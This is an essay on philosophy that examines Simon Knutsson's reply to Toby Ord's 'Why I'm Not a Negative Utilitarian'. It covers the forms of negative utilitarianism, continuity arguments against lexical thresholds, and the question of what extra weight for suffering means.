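# Simon Knutsson's reply to Toby Ord's "Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian"

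## The two essays and the views they argue about

Negative utilitarianism (NU) is a family of moral views that give more weight to suffering than to happiness, or give weight only to suffering. It is an offshoot of utilitarianism, which traditionally holds that the right act is the one that brings about the greatest sum of happiness minus suffering, with equal weight for both. Negative utilitarians agree that we should bring about the best outcome, but they reject the equal weighting.

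The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord posted *Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian* on his website on 28 February 2013 to try to talk people out of negative utilitarianism. He was writing for friends and acquaintances in effective altruism, a movement of people who try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. He was surprised that some of them identified as negative utilitarians. Simon Knutsson (2016) replied in *Thoughts on Ord's "Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian"*, which he first wrote on 14 June 2016. He last revised it substantially on 1 July 2018 and added one source in September 2022.

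Ord traces negative utilitarianism to Karl Popper, who denied in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945) that suffering and happiness are morally symmetrical. Popper wanted to replace the greatest happiness of the greatest number with "the least amount of avoidable suffering for all". R. N. Smart named the principle "negative utilitarianism" in the journal *Mind* in 1958, and objected that anyone who followed it would have to support destroying the world. According to Ord, Popper replied that he had meant it only as a rule of thumb for public policy.

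Magnus Vinding, in the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Point-by-point critique of Ord's "Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian"* (2022), thinks this understates Popper's claim. The passage Ord quotes comes from a note to Popper's ninth chapter, far from the three principles Ord connects it to, which Popper described as the most important in a humanitarian ethics. Ord and Vinding agree that Popper was not a utilitarian, but he did believe in the asymmetry between suffering and happiness that Ord sets out to attack.

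### Four forms of negative utilitarianism

Ord builds every form of negative utilitarianism from consequentialism, the claim that the right act is the one with the best outcome, and an axiology, a ranking of outcomes from better to worse. The forms differ only in their axiology. Suppose a city can hold a festival that would give each visitor a day of joy. Suppose also that the festival would have no later effects and that cancelling it would make nobody unhappy.

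According to Absolute NU, only suffering counts. If the festival would hurt nobody, holding it is no better than cancelling it, and if one visitor would sprain an ankle, the city should cancel. According to Lexical NU, happiness counts too, but no amount of it can outweigh any suffering, however small. The name comes from dictionary order, where the second letter matters only when the first letters are the same. On this view, the city should hold the harmless festival because it would make people happy, but should cancel it to prevent a single sprained ankle, even if a billion people would have enjoyed it.

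Under Lexical Threshold NU, the joy of enough visitors can make up for the ankle, but no amount of happiness can make up for suffering beyond some amount. If the fireworks would leave one person to die slowly of burns, a defender of this view may say that no number of happy visitors could make the festival worth holding. Under Weak NU, enough happiness can outweigh any suffering, but it takes more happiness than a traditional utilitarian would require. Say the burns amount to 1,000 units of suffering and suffering counts ten times as much as happiness. The city then needs more than 10,000 units of joy, while a traditional utilitarian would accept anything over 1,000. Ord also allows this ratio to change with the amount of suffering. Knutsson, unlike Ord, counts Lexical Threshold NU as a kind of weak NU.

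Ord then describes two positions that resemble NU in practice but are traditional utilitarianism (he calls it Classical Utilitarianism) with an added empirical belief. Strong Practically-Negative Utilitarianism adds the belief that suffering outweighs happiness in all or most human lives, which Ord rejects. Weak Practically-Negative Utilitarianism adds only the belief that relieving suffering is more effective in many common cases. Ord accepts this position and thinks it best accommodates the intuitions that draw people to NU. Vinding notes that the two positions leave a gap, since someone could think most human lives are happy and still think that relieving suffering is almost always the better use of effort, for instance because non-human animals are so numerous and so badly off.

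### Ord's case and Knutsson's aim

Ord is "very sympathetic towards Utilitarianism" and does not argue against the utilitarian half of NU. He argues that nobody can hold the asymmetry plausibly and coherently. He starts with the strongest form, Absolute NU. He expects anyone who feels the force of his objection to move to Lexical NU, then to a version with a threshold, and then to Weak NU. He thinks Weak NU makes sense only if we measure happiness and suffering by what they contribute to well-being, that is, to how good or bad a life is for the person who lives it. He then raises his main objection, which he directs at all four forms. He admits that a determined defender could evade each argument individually, but asks whether, after all of them, NU looks like "a bad thing to bet the future of our world on".

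| Ord's argument, in his order | Target | Does Knutsson's essay reply? |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of support: no mainstream philosopher has held the view | NU in general | Yes |
| World destruction: NU would favour ending the world | NU that only minimises suffering | Yes |
| Indifference: a utopia could lose nearly all its joy and nothing would be worse | Absolute NU | No |
| Pinprick: the same loss would be worth it to spare one pinprick | Lexical NU | No |
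| Continuity: small steps connect agony to a pinprick, which leaves no room for a threshold | Lexical Threshold NU | Yes |
| Incoherence: no common scale gives sense to "suffering counts more" | Weak NU | Yes, largely by referring to a companion essay |
| Worse for everyone: NU forbids trades that improve people's lives | All forms | Yes |
| Practical implications: deaths become good and much health care harmful | Forms on which the average life is bad | Yes |
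| Rival explanations: other theories fit the same intuitions | All forms | No |

Knutsson does not reply to two objections in the middle of the table, though Ord ranks them as more damaging than the continuity argument, to which Knutsson devotes a section. Someone who holds Absolute or Lexical NU and wants help with the utopia cases will have to look elsewhere, for instance to Vinding.

Knutsson argues that Ord's essay is a bad place to learn about NU, which is a narrower aim than defending the view. His complaint is that Ord makes strong claims without caveats and does not send the reader to the published work that challenges them. He thinks Ord should have warned readers that he was no expert on NU or, if he knew the literature, pointed to it. In a later essay about effective altruism, Knutsson (2019) is harsher, saying that Ord wrote with the standing of a university researcher for people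 who could not tell how one-sided the text was. The criticism is fair about the missing references, but Ord called his piece a note to friends and said plainly which side he was on.

Knutsson had worked for the charity evaluator GiveWell and at some point became a researcher at the Foundational Research Institute, which described its task as examining "how humanity can best reduce suffering in the future" (quoted in Häggström 2016, *Advisor at the Foundational Research Institute*). He mentions the research job without a starting date, so it is unclear whether he already had it in June 2016. In his reply to Ord, he thanks Brian Tomasik, Lukas Gloor and David Althaus for discussions but does not name an employer. Gloor and Althaus were writing on the institute's behalf by 2019.

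Knutsson's own moral view, as he later described it, also fits none of the four forms. In *My moral view*, Knutsson (2023) places himself within suffering-focused ethics, a label for any moral view, utilitarian or not, that gives special priority to reducing suffering. He does not rely on an overarching theory. He thinks that nothing has positive value in itself and that an empty world is the best possible one. These claims are as bleak as anything in Absolute NU, but he does not conclude that we should do whatever minimises suffering. He puts preventing extreme suffering first, "broadly speaking", but does not think it overrides everything else, and he thinks being honest and considerate matters for its own sake.

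### Who has supported negative utilitarianism?

Ord writes in his opening paragraph that, to the best of his knowledge, NU "has never been supported by any mainstream philosopher, living or dead". He addresses three likely exceptions in a footnote. He says that David Benatar's view concerns population ethics (the ethics of creating people), and that neither Schopenhauer nor Buddhism appears to be consequentialist.

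Knutsson answers with six cases, and they are of very different quality. The best is a 1995 work by Gustaf Arrhenius and Krister Bykvist, who "reveal" themselves as "members of the negative utilitarian family" and go looking for an acceptable version of the theory. They give disutility greater weight than utility, which is Weak NU. (The two later supervised Knutsson's doctoral work, as his Stockholm University page records. He applied for doctoral study only in 2017, and in any case the words are theirs.)

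Two more of the six come close to Lexical Threshold NU. Ingemar Hedenius, writing in 1955, counted both positive and negative well-being and thought some evils so bad that no good could counterbalance them. But he also recognised values other than well-being, so Knutsson says Hedenius does not qualify as a utilitarian. Joseph Mendola proposed in 1990 to judge actions by the worst outcomes they could lead to, and to improve the worst-off moment of experience in the world. Mendola says this "resembles" NU, and Vinding lists it among views similar to Lexical Threshold NU. The fit is odd because a rule about the single worst moment does not add up suffering.

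In 1996 Clark Wolf defended what he called negative critical level utilitarianism, which aims to minimise suffering and deprivation. Vinding counts him as a defender of Lexical NU, but Wolf meant the principle only for social and population choices. J. W. N. Watkins is the closest of the six to Absolute NU, though he also regarded some things as bad that need not involve suffering. In 1963 he described himself as "sort of" a negative utilitarian, "anti-evil rather than pro-good".

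Thomas Metzinger's 2003 "principle of negative utilitarianism" is that we should minimise the overall amount of conscious suffering whenever possible. He offers it as something people can share whatever their other commitments and positive goals, and he mentions individual rights as a complication. The principle is therefore common ground between moral theories and, despite its name, is hard to assign to any one of Ord's forms.

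Ord's sentence is false as he wrote it, because he lists Weak NU among the "types of true NU", and two academic philosophers had endorsed a view of that kind eighteen years earlier. His qualifier, "To the best of my knowledge", only makes the mistake an honest one. If we read "negative utilitarianism" as Absolute NU, which Knutsson says is what philosophers usually mean by it, the six names are much weaker counterexamples. Watkins hedges, Wolf restricts the principle's scope, and Knutsson allows that the lack of support may be real for the strict view. The list also covers half a century and still has to include several people whose views only come close to NU, which is some evidence that NU has had few academic supporters.

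Buddhism is a harder case than Ord suggests in his footnote. Knutsson cites Charles Goodman, a scholar of Buddhist ethics, who finds it difficult to deny that the Buddhist thinker Santideva was "a consequentialist of some kind". Goodman also discusses whether to read Santideva as a negative utilitarian. His reading does not settle what Santideva thought, but it shows that the question is open.

Vinding makes a better complaint about Ord's opening. Ord counts supporters of NU and then says that his real target is the asymmetry, which has many more supporters. Vinding lists Epicurus, W. D. Ross, G. E. Moore and Jamie Mayerfeld among them. Knutsson makes a similar point by citing James Griffin, who believed in 1979 that Popper had "answered for the majority" in denying the symmetry. Griffin was giving an impression without a survey to support it, as was the unnamed professor who told Knutsson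 by email that "everyone" is a prioritarian nowadays. But the point about Ord's target does not depend on exact numbers, because many people who believe in the asymmetry are not utilitarians, and a count of negative utilitarians leaves them out. Traditional utilitarianism would not do well in a general poll of philosophers either, and Ord concedes that it is "not widely accepted".

### Ord's rival explanations

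Ord closes by arguing that even if many people feel that suffering has a special claim on us, other theories explain this feeling better than NU does. His first candidate is prioritarianism, the view that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. When Popper contrasts a suffering person with "a man who is doing well anyway", he changes both the kind of benefit and how well off the recipient is. Ord separates the two by asking whether you would spare a very fortunate person some minor suffering or give some happiness to a person whose life is wretched. If you lean towards the wretched person, or even hesitate, then concern for the worst off explains at least part of the feeling that suffering has a special claim.

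Vinding replies that the test invites misreading, because we naturally assume that a lucky person will shrug off a minor pain and that a little happiness will relieve a wretched person's suffering. He proposes instead a choice between preventing extreme suffering for someone whose life is otherwise excellent and giving people with wretched lives a number of isolated pleasures that relieve nothing. He suspects that most people would prevent the suffering. He is probably right, but his test is also flawed, because a prioritarian who looks at moments rather than whole lives would make the same choice. A person in agony is, while it lasts, about as badly off as anyone can be. Neither author reports having tried his test on anyone.

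Not everyone agrees that prioritarianism is a rival to NU. In *Why I'm (Not) a Negative Utilitarian*, Contestabile (2016) rejects Absolute, Lexical and Weak NU as implausible. He defends a "moderate" NU, which leaves each person to balance the good and bad within their own life and gives extra weight to suffering only when comparing different people. He calls this functionally equivalent to prioritarianism, but the equivalence is easy to get because he chooses the weights to produce it. Knutsson mentions weak NU's similarity to prioritarianism as a sign that weak NU might be popular, while Ord appeals to prioritarianism's popularity as a reason to abandon NU.

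Ord's second possible explanation is population ethics. If you would rather relieve existing misery than create new happy people, perhaps you see little value in creating people. On some theories, creating people has little value, but the happiness of those who already exist still counts. Vinding reverses the explanation: we may see no urgency in creating happy people because happiness is less urgent than suffering. We can't tell from this case alone who is right. But Popper's own example is evidence against Ord's explanation, because the man who is doing well already exists and no one new is created.

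Ord suggests that other intuitions belong to non-consequentialist ethics. Many people think we have a duty to prevent suffering, but that increasing happiness is good without being a duty. Many also recoil from a utopia whose founders had to force suffering on innocent people. Ord remarks that such a utopia would still repel us if it contained less suffering overall than the alternative, which NU cannot explain. Vinding disagrees, arguing that most of us think it is justified to cause some suffering to prevent more of it, but not to produce pleasure. On the intuition about duty, he cites Wolf's 1997 work, which treats happiness as valuable but promoting it as optional within a partly consequentialist view.

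Ord's last suggestion is that traditional utilitarianism already gives us reason to prioritize relieving suffering. Resources usually achieve more when spent on the miserable than on the already happy, so a utilitarian who weighs happiness and suffering equally will still put relief first most of the time. This works well for ordinary cases, but it fails in Vinding's example, where we add lives full of extreme suffering to the world together with a vast number of tiny, isolated pleasures. If there are enough pleasures, the traditional utilitarian has to call the result an improvement, and the example includes no practical side effects that could count against it.

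## Can some suffering outweigh any amount of happiness?

Vinding's example will push some people towards Lexical Threshold NU, the view that no amount of happiness can make up for suffering beyond some amount. Ord's example of someone who holds this view is the philosopher David Pearce, who writes that no amount of happiness could justify the horrors of Auschwitz. Ord shares the horror but does not trust his own sense of the comparison, which sets the suffering of millions of people against the lives of billions. He says we feel much the same about a million people suffering as about a billion. With his continuity argument, he tries to make progress without relying on such feelings.

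### Down to a pinprick and up again

A long series of pains could run from extreme agony down to a pinprick, each barely distinguishable from the one before. If a million people suffering at any level is only finitely many times as bad as a million people suffering at the next level down, then multiplying these ratios together gives a finite number. A million people in extreme agony is therefore only finitely many times as bad as a million people each feeling a pinprick. Removing these people one at a time then shows that a million pinpricks are only finitely many times as bad as one, unless some single pinprick makes things infinitely worse.

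Ord can now bring happiness into the comparison, because a defender of Lexical Threshold NU agrees that some amount of happiness can outweigh one pinprick. He supposes that a happy year of life with no suffering would be enough. Sparing the million people their agony is then only finitely many times as good as a happy year. He then adds happiness, increasing the value by a tiny amount each time, until there is enough to outweigh the agony.

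As an invented example, suppose there are 1,000 steps from a pinprick up to agony, and each step makes the pain 10 per cent worse. Agony is then about 2.5 × 10⁴¹ times as bad as a pinprick. If a million people suffer the agony, and pinpricks simply add up, about 2.5 × 10⁴⁷ happy years would balance it. Nobody could supply that much happiness, but according to Lexical Threshold NU no amount would be enough even in theory.

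To resist the argument, a defender has to break the chain somewhere. Ord sees three places to do it:

- There are two very similar intensities of pain, and the slightly stronger one is infinitely worse.
- There is a number of pinpricks such that adding one more makes things infinitely worse.
- There is a tiny amount of value such that no amount of happiness could improve the world by that much.

He finds all of these very unintuitive, though he can imagine someone accepting one "if they really needed to".

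Knutsson believes that these are not the only options. He says a defender need only claim that some suffering is worse than any number of certain other things, without calling it "infinitely worse" than anything. He also says the threshold can be vague, just as some people are bald and others are not, even though no single hair separates the two groups. He adds that the value of happiness might have a ceiling.

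He is right about infinity. Nebel points out in *Totalism Without Repugnance* that if a good were infinitely valuable, any chance of getting it would also have infinite expected value, so we could not prefer a large chance to a small one. The claim that enough of one thing is better than any amount of another does not have this implication. But this helps the defender only if Ord's objection depends on the word "infinitely".

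### A ceiling on the value of happiness

Suppose the happiness in the world can never be worth more than 1 million units in total. Enough happiness can then outweigh suffering with a disvalue of 500,000, but no amount can outweigh suffering with a disvalue of 2 million. Knutsson gives these figures only as an illustration.

A ceiling does not require a jump. Let *h* be the amount of happiness in the world, and let its value be

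V(h) = 1,000,000 × h / (h + 1,000,000).

The first units of happiness count almost in full and each later one counts for a little less. The happiness it takes to balance suffering rises steeply as the suffering approaches the ceiling:

| Disvalue of the suffering | Happiness that balances it |
|---|---|
| 500,000 | 1 million |
| 900,000 | 9 million |
| 990,000 | 99 million |
| 999,999 | about 1 trillion |
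| 1,000,000 or more | no amount |

This curve is smooth everywhere, so Ord is wrong that a defender must believe in "a very strange discontinuity". But his list of options does cover the curve, because anyone who adopts it accepts that there is an amount of value by which no happiness could improve the world. Once the world contains 99 million units of happiness, worth 990,000, no further happiness can add more than 10,000. Knutsson finds Ord's wording hard to understand and wonders whether Ord meant it to include ceilings.

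A ceiling is a problem because it makes the worth of new happiness depend on how much happiness there is elsewhere. On this curve, a million units of happiness are worth 500,000 in a world that had none, but only about 99 in a world that already had 99 million. If those 99 million units belonged to people on a distant planet, we would need to know about them to judge whether a festival on Earth was worth one visitor's burns. Nebel rejects diminishing value between people for this reason. *The weight of suffering* (Mogensen 2022) quotes Derek Parfit's version of the objection, that "research in Egyptology cannot be relevant to our decision whether to have children".

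If the ceiling on the value of happiness applied to each life instead of to the whole world, every new happy life would add as much value as the last, and enough of them would outweigh any suffering.

A ceiling also doesn't single out agony. If a mild headache has a disvalue of 1 and headaches add up, no amount of happiness can outweigh 2 million headaches, although slightly more than one unit of happiness could outweigh any one of them. I doubt Pearce had this in mind when he wrote about Auschwitz. Knutsson adds in a footnote that diminishing value may not be the most plausible way to develop the idea.

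### What a chain of small steps proves

Someone who wants to single out agony will say that enough happiness can outweigh any number of headaches, but no amount can outweigh the agony. It seems to follow that the agony is worse than any number of headaches, because if some number of headaches were at least as bad, the happiness that outweighed them would outweigh the agony too.

Five months after he first wrote his reply to Ord, Knutsson (2016) explained the standard objection to claims of this kind in an introductory essay, *Value Lexicality*. Larry Temkin, Alastair Norcross and Stuart Rachels formulated early versions of it in the 1990s. Knutsson sets out a version by Gustaf Arrhenius, who had declared himself a negative utilitarian in 1995. Arrhenius also worked on the argument with Wlodek Rabinowicz. One bad thing is *lexically worse* than another if some amount of it is worse than any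 amount of the other. The argument uses a chain such as torture, terrible disease, less serious disease, severe headache, moderate headache and mild headache, with as many steps in between as you like. It assumes that we can compare any two amounts of these things and that "at least as bad as" is transitive (if A is at least as bad as B, and B as C, then A is at least as bad as C). Under these assumptions, if torture is lexically worse than mild headaches, then at least one thing in the chain must be lexically worse than a neighbouring one.

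To see why, suppose that moderate headaches are the first thing down the chain from torture that torture is lexically worse than. Then some amount of torture, perhaps a year, is worse than any number of moderate headaches. Severe headaches come just before moderate ones in the chain, so torture is not lexically worse than severe headaches. That means some number of severe headaches, say a billion, is at least as bad as the year of torture. Those billion severe headaches must then be worse than any number of moderate ones, which makes severe headaches lexically worse than moderate headaches.

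This proof uses neither infinity nor units of badness, so Ord can drop the phrase "infinitely worse" and keep his objection.

Philosophers disagree about how much this matters. According to Knutsson, Arrhenius finds it implausible that one bad could be lexically worse than a slightly milder one, while Rabinowicz is not worried about it. J. Klocksiem suggests that a break might come between mere discomfort, such as a mosquito bite, and real pain, such as a skinned knee. A break there does little to help someone who wants to protect the victims of torture, because enough skinned knees could still be worse than torture.

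The blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *Infinite Dust Specks Are Worse Than One Torture*, illustrates the small steps with hot water. One person sits in water at 200 degrees. Surely it would be worse for 100 people to sit in water at 199.99 degrees, and worse still for 10,000 people to sit in water at 199.98. After 10,000 such steps, the water is at 100 degrees and the number of people is 1 followed by 20,000 zeros. Anyone who rejects the argument has to say that, at some step, a hundredth of a degree matters more than any increase in the number of victims. Bentham's Bulldog runs the same argument on duration, replacing each ten-minute pain with 100,000 pains of the same intensity that last a second less.

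Aaron Bergman, who thinks that some suffering cannot be "offset" by any amount of happiness, denies that all the steps are small. He was answering his friend Max Alexander, in *Against Lexical Suffering Focused Utilitarianism*. Alexander imagines a mugger who threatens to inflict extreme suffering on one person unless we inflict slightly milder suffering on a million others. If the milder suffering can never add up to the extreme kind, we should agree, and keep agreeing as the mugger raises the number. Alexander thinks setting a threshold for total suffering is no better, because whether a poke with a paperclip is worth an ice cream might then depend on whether somebody broke a leg 10,000 years ago.

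Bergman replied that suffering just below the threshold feels extremely different from suffering above it. He suggested that we can keep making agony less bad without ever crossing the threshold, just as we can subtract 1/3 from 1, then 1/9, then 1/27, and never reach 0.2. He admits that the analogy is imperfect. His steps shrink towards zero, but Ord's are all just large enough to detect, and a chain of detectable steps eventually reaches the bottom of the scale. Bergman's argument requires a gap in what people can feel, with no pains in between, and he offers no evidence of one in his reply.

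### Amounts that we cannot compare

The proof assumes that, of any two amounts of suffering, either one is worse or they are equally bad. We needed this assumption to get from "the year of torture is not worse than every number of severe headaches" to "some number of severe headaches is at least as bad as the year of torture."

Nebel illustrates the possibility with two Beatles albums, *Revolver* and *Rubber Soul*. Neither seems better than the other, but adding one more great song to *Revolver* would not necessarily have made it better than *Rubber Soul*. If the two albums had been equally good, any such improvement would have made *Revolver* better.

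Without comparability, we can prove only the weaker claim that somewhere in the chain there are two neighbouring pains where no amount of the milder one is worse than a certain amount of the more severe one. Otherwise every amount of each pain would have a worse amount of the next pain down, and we could get from a year of torture to some number of mild headaches that was worse. Knutsson thinks the weaker claim is easier to accept, and I agree. The defender has to say only that no number of moderate headaches is worse than a billion severe ones, not that the billion severe ones are worse than any number of moderate ones.

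Nebel holds a lexical view himself. He thinks that if we could either spare a prisoner a few hours of torture or relieve the minor headaches of enough people, either choice may be permissible. But he thinks it would be wrong to relieve any number of minor headaches if we could instead spare the prisoner a whole year of torture.

### Vague thresholds

Critics of the vagueness reply often say that an argument about what is better or worse has a different form from the puzzle about baldness. Thomas (2021), in *Are Spectrum Arguments Defused by Vagueness?*, answers them with an argument about pleasures that works the same way as that puzzle. In his example, one pleasure *outdoes* another if it is ecstatic for at least as long and has more total intensity. The sequence starts with an ecstatic pleasure, and each later pleasure is twice as long and slightly less intense than the one before. Each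 seems to outdo its predecessor, because such a small drop in intensity surely cannot stop a pleasure from being ecstatic. But the last pleasure is barely noticeable and never ecstatic, so it cannot outdo the first. The puzzle comes entirely from the vagueness of "ecstatic".

Supervaluationism, a theory of vagueness, counts a statement as true only if it would be true on every acceptable way of making our words precise. On this theory, it is true that "ecstatic" has a cut-off somewhere in the chain, but it is not true of any particular point that the cut-off lies there. A defender of Lexical Threshold NU can likewise say that some pain is lexically worse than its neighbour, though there is no particular pair of which this is definitely true.

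Knutsson is right that the threshold need not be sharp. But he has only explained why we cannot find the break. If we keep ordinary logic and comparability, there are still two very similar pains, one of which is lexically worse than the other.

Bentham's Bulldog objects that it cannot be vague whether something is infinitely bad. A defender who has already given up talk of infinity can ignore this, but may still feel uneasy about letting so much depend on a vague boundary. Nebel replies that we do this all the time, as when we say that an act is permissible only if someone freely consented to it. He adds that traditional utilitarians have a similar problem. In a series of lives from excellent to horrible, each worse than the last by a nanosecond of mild pleasure, at some point a life worth living comes just before one that is not, and any number of the first is better than any number of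 the second. This is a fair point against anyone who thinks that only lexical views have such breaks. But it is a smaller problem for Ord than it seems, because both lives have values very close to zero, and it hardly matters which of them one person gets.

We could also give up ordinary logic. Knutsson (2021), in *Many-valued logic and sequence arguments in value theory*, allows statements to be true to any degree from 0 to 1, so that losing one more hair can make it slightly truer that someone is bald. Whether the argument from small steps still works then depends on how we define transitivity. Imagine a chain of 100 comparisons, each true to degree 0.99. If the comparison between the two ends must be at least as true as the least true comparison in the chain, it is true to at least degree 0.99. If each step can lower the degree of truth by 0.01, the comparison between the two ends may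 be true only to degree 0.

Knutsson proves that the argument is valid given any of several strong forms of transitivity, together with a form of comparability, but invalid given weaker forms. He tentatively finds almost all of the strong forms problematic, but allows that a few moderately strong ones might be acceptable and would still make the argument valid. Even then, someone could partly avoid the argument by stating the lexical claim more weakly. This analysis is more careful than his reply to Ord, where the comparison with baldness takes up a few sentences.

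### An argument for the threshold

So far the defender has only been fending off an objection. Mogensen, in a working paper from 2022 that Mogensen published in the *Journal of Philosophy* in 2024, gives an argument that leads to Lexical Threshold NU. He states the view in terms of whole lives: there is a kind of tortured life so bad that it would be better not to add even one to the world, however many good lives came with it. He starts from two claims that he expects many people to find plausible:

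- Some number of tortured lives, say ten billion, is worse than any number of lives that are almost but not quite worth living.
- However many good lives we add to the world, the addition is for the worse if enough lives not worth living come with them, even if each of those falls only just short.

He also assumes comparability, transitivity, and that people whom a choice does not affect make no difference to which outcome is better.

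First he shows that even one tortured life is worse than any number of slightly bad ones. Suppose one tortured life were no worse than a thousand slightly bad lives. Then two tortured lives would be no worse than two thousand slightly bad ones, and ten billion would be no worse than ten trillion, which contradicts the first claim. The same reasoning works for any other number in place of a thousand. By the second claim, for any number of happy lives, some number of slightly bad lives would outweigh them. One tortured life is worse than all of those slightly bad lives, so it outweighs the happy lives too.

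Mogensen does not say that we should accept this conclusion, and he doubts that intuition supports it directly. In Ursula K. Le Guin's story "The Ones Who Walk Away from Omelas", the happiness of a whole city depends on the misery of one child in a cellar. Many readers sympathise with the citizens who leave. Mogensen thinks this is because the city wrongs the child by using it. He then imagines a child who suffers in a far-off country and contributes nothing to the city's happiness, but whom we could rescue only by destroying that happiness. In this case, he no longer feels that we should rescue the child.

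Giving up comparability does not help much. The argument then shows only that no amount of happiness can make up for some *number* of tortured lives, perhaps ten billion. But Mogensen cites an estimate that we should expect 10²⁸ future people, and ten billion is a billionth of a billionth of that.

Someone who rejects the second claim has to say that some lives are so good that adding them justifies adding any number of slightly bad ones. Mogensen finds this worth considering, partly because so many animals may have lives just short of being worth living. American farms alone produced nearly 9 billion chickens for meat in 2007. If the best human lives can outweigh any number of lives like theirs, it is easier to believe that the world is good on balance.

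Ord would presumably reject the first claim, because it is itself a lexical claim and his small-steps argument against Lexical Threshold NU applies to it too. But he would then have to say that ten billion long lives of unbroken agony are less bad than some vast number of lives that are almost worth living, and many people who accepted his argument when it ended at a pinprick will not want to say that.

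## What extra weight for suffering means, and whether it harms people

Ord expects people who give up on a threshold to fall back on Weak NU, which gives suffering more weight than happiness. In the festival example, each unit of suffering from the burns counted ten times as much as a unit of joy. Ord asks what these units could be. We may be able to rank pains by intensity, and joys by intensity, without knowing which joy is the same size as which pain. Until we can match them, we can't say what it means for suffering to count ten times as much, so Weak NU looks incoherent.

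Ord can think of only two ways to compare the sizes of a joy and a pain. The first is to call them the same size when they matter equally morally. Happiness and suffering then count equally by definition, so Weak NU becomes traditional utilitarianism. The second is to call them the same size when they make equal and opposite differences to someone's well-being. Giving suffering extra moral weight then makes sense, but Weak NU faces what Ord considers the main argument against NU, that it makes people worse off.

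### Finding a common unit

Knutsson (2016) answered the charge of incoherence four days before he replied to Ord, in the essay *What Is the Difference Between Weak Negative and Non-Negative Ethical Views?* He points out that "equal weight" needs a common unit just as much as "extra weight" does. The claim that a mile is worth as much as a kilogram needs as much explanation as the claim that it is worth twice as much.

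He is right about the phrase, but a traditional utilitarian doesn't need it. She can tell us to bring about as much well-being as possible and count happiness and suffering only insofar as they make people's lives better or worse. A supporter of Weak NU can use the same measure of well-being, but then faces Ord's main argument. To avoid that argument, the supporter needs a way to match joys with pains before deciding how much either matters to anyone.

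People have proposed several ways to compare the size of a joy with the size of a pain. Francis Edgeworth suggested in 1881 that we count barely noticeable differences, and Torbjörn Tännsjö has developed the idea. A joy forty such steps above neutral would be the same size as a pain forty steps below. Jamie Mayerfeld thinks we can match joys and pains by intuition. Vinding suggests comparing their felt intensity, though he admits it is questionable whether one scale could cover both. Benthamite, in a short video on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes building the happiest possible brain and the most miserable possible brain from the same number of elementary particles, and counting each as one unit. A commenter replied that there might be a hundred thousand such scales, each with its own exchange rate, and Benthamite agreed this was a good point.

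Any of these scales, if it worked, would make Weak NU coherent. But "suffering counts twice as much" could be true when we measure in noticeable steps and false when we measure in particles, so the ratio means little until we know the unit. Many philosophers doubt that any unit would work. According to *The Unity and Commensurability of Pleasures and Pains* (2013), their standard objection is that pleasures and pains have no common property that we could measure.

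Knutsson has doubts too, and largely accepts an objection that Thomas Hurka describes, drawing on James Griffin. The objection is that when we call a pain more intense than a pleasure, we may only mean that the pain is more bad than the pleasure is good. A traditional utilitarian might say that the misery of a depressed person about to commit suicide is matched by the joy of a researcher who makes the discovery she has worked towards all her life. A supporter of Weak NU might answer that it would take a heroin rush to match that misery, or a happiness no human has ever felt. The two disagree about the amounts of happiness and suffering, rather than giving different weights to the same amounts, and their disagreement is at least partly about values.

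Knutsson therefore often uses "weak negative" as a label for people who tend to judge suffering more severe, compared with happiness, than others do. This concedes a good deal to Ord, because if nobody can measure the amounts of suffering and happiness independently, no principle separates Weak NU from traditional utilitarianism. Its supporters only judge particular cases more pessimistically, though those judgments could still be right.

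Lexical Threshold NU has less need for a common unit of suffering and happiness. Someone can say that a certain agony is worse than any amount of happiness is good without a scale for both, just as she could say that it is worse than any amount of heat is good. Knutsson suggests that she could even identify the agony by pointing to an example. She would still have to say how milder suffering compares with happiness.

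### Everyday trades

Ord's main argument starts from the way people accept some suffering for the sake of happiness in ordinary life. They go to the gym, work hard to afford nicer food and run for the bus to get to the theatre on time. These trades can make their lives better, but Absolute and Lexical NU never allow them. Weak NU allows them only if the person gains more happiness for the suffering than she herself would require. Ord adds that, other things being equal, we would have a duty to stop our friends and family from making such trades, which he finds absurd.

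Knutsson replies that these are poor examples. A healthy person who runs for a bus probably isn't suffering. If we define suffering broadly enough to include her effort, such effort usually prevents more suffering than it causes. Exercise helps prevent poor sleep and health problems, and a good job spares people worse ones. He doubts that a negative utilitarian would in practice interfere with friends' choices, and notes that every form of utilitarianism sometimes overrides people's views about their own good, unless it defines their good by their preferences.

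Ord also mentions someone who stays for the end of a film although she is very hungry. Knutsson assumes nobody can be happy and suffer at the same moment, so he imagines her experience is unpleasant overall until the ending makes it pleasant. If she would feel frustrated or disappointed after walking out, staying can be right under every form of NU. If she would feel nothing bad, she should leave under Absolute and Lexical NU, and Knutsson finds this sensible.

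Knutsson then offers a cleaner case, in which a medical company pays someone to be ill for a day and she spends the money only on replacing a decent sparkling wine with champagne. If NU implies that this is imprudent, he thinks that implication is reasonable. But a traditional utilitarian can also call it imprudent, because slightly better wine doesn't make up for a day of illness. NU is harder to defend when the trade is a good one, since Absolute and Lexical NU also rule out accepting a minute of discomfort in exchange for the happiest year of someone's life, if that year would not prevent any suffering.

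### Ten units of happiness for five of suffering

Ord's formal case excludes the side effects. Everyone wants to accept 5 units of suffering to gain 10 units of happiness. Ord measures both by their contribution to well-being, so each person would be 5 units better off. If suffering has three times the moral weight of happiness, the trade has a moral value of 10 − 15 = −5 per person, so Weak NU implies that we should prevent it.

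Knutsson thinks a negative utilitarian can avoid this in two ways. The first is to say that suffering is also worse for the person than happiness is good for her. This requires a unit that does not already measure well-being, such as the noticeable step. Suppose she trades 5 steps of suffering for 10 steps of happiness, and suffering counts three times as much for her as happiness. The trade then lowers her well-being by 5, so it is bad for her as well as morally bad. If Ord says that the trade raises her well-being by 5, she must be suffering less than we supposed, and the negative utilitarian would approve of the trade.

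The same 10 steps of happiness for 5 of suffering come out differently depending on where the extra weight enters:

| Weight of suffering for her | Moral weight of suffering | Value of the trade to her | Moral value of the trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | +5 | +5 |
| 1 | 3 | +5 | −5 |
| 3 | 3 | −5 | −5 |
| 1.5 | 3 | +2.5 | −5 |

Ord's objection applies to the second and fourth rows, where the trade is good for her but morally bad. It does not apply to the third row, but Ord could reply that the view there is traditional utilitarianism with a gloomier account of well-being. He says that Classical Utilitarianism judges an outcome by the sum of people's well-being, and the view in the third row does the same. Knutsson defined traditional utilitarianism in much the same way six years later, in *The world destruction argument* (2019).

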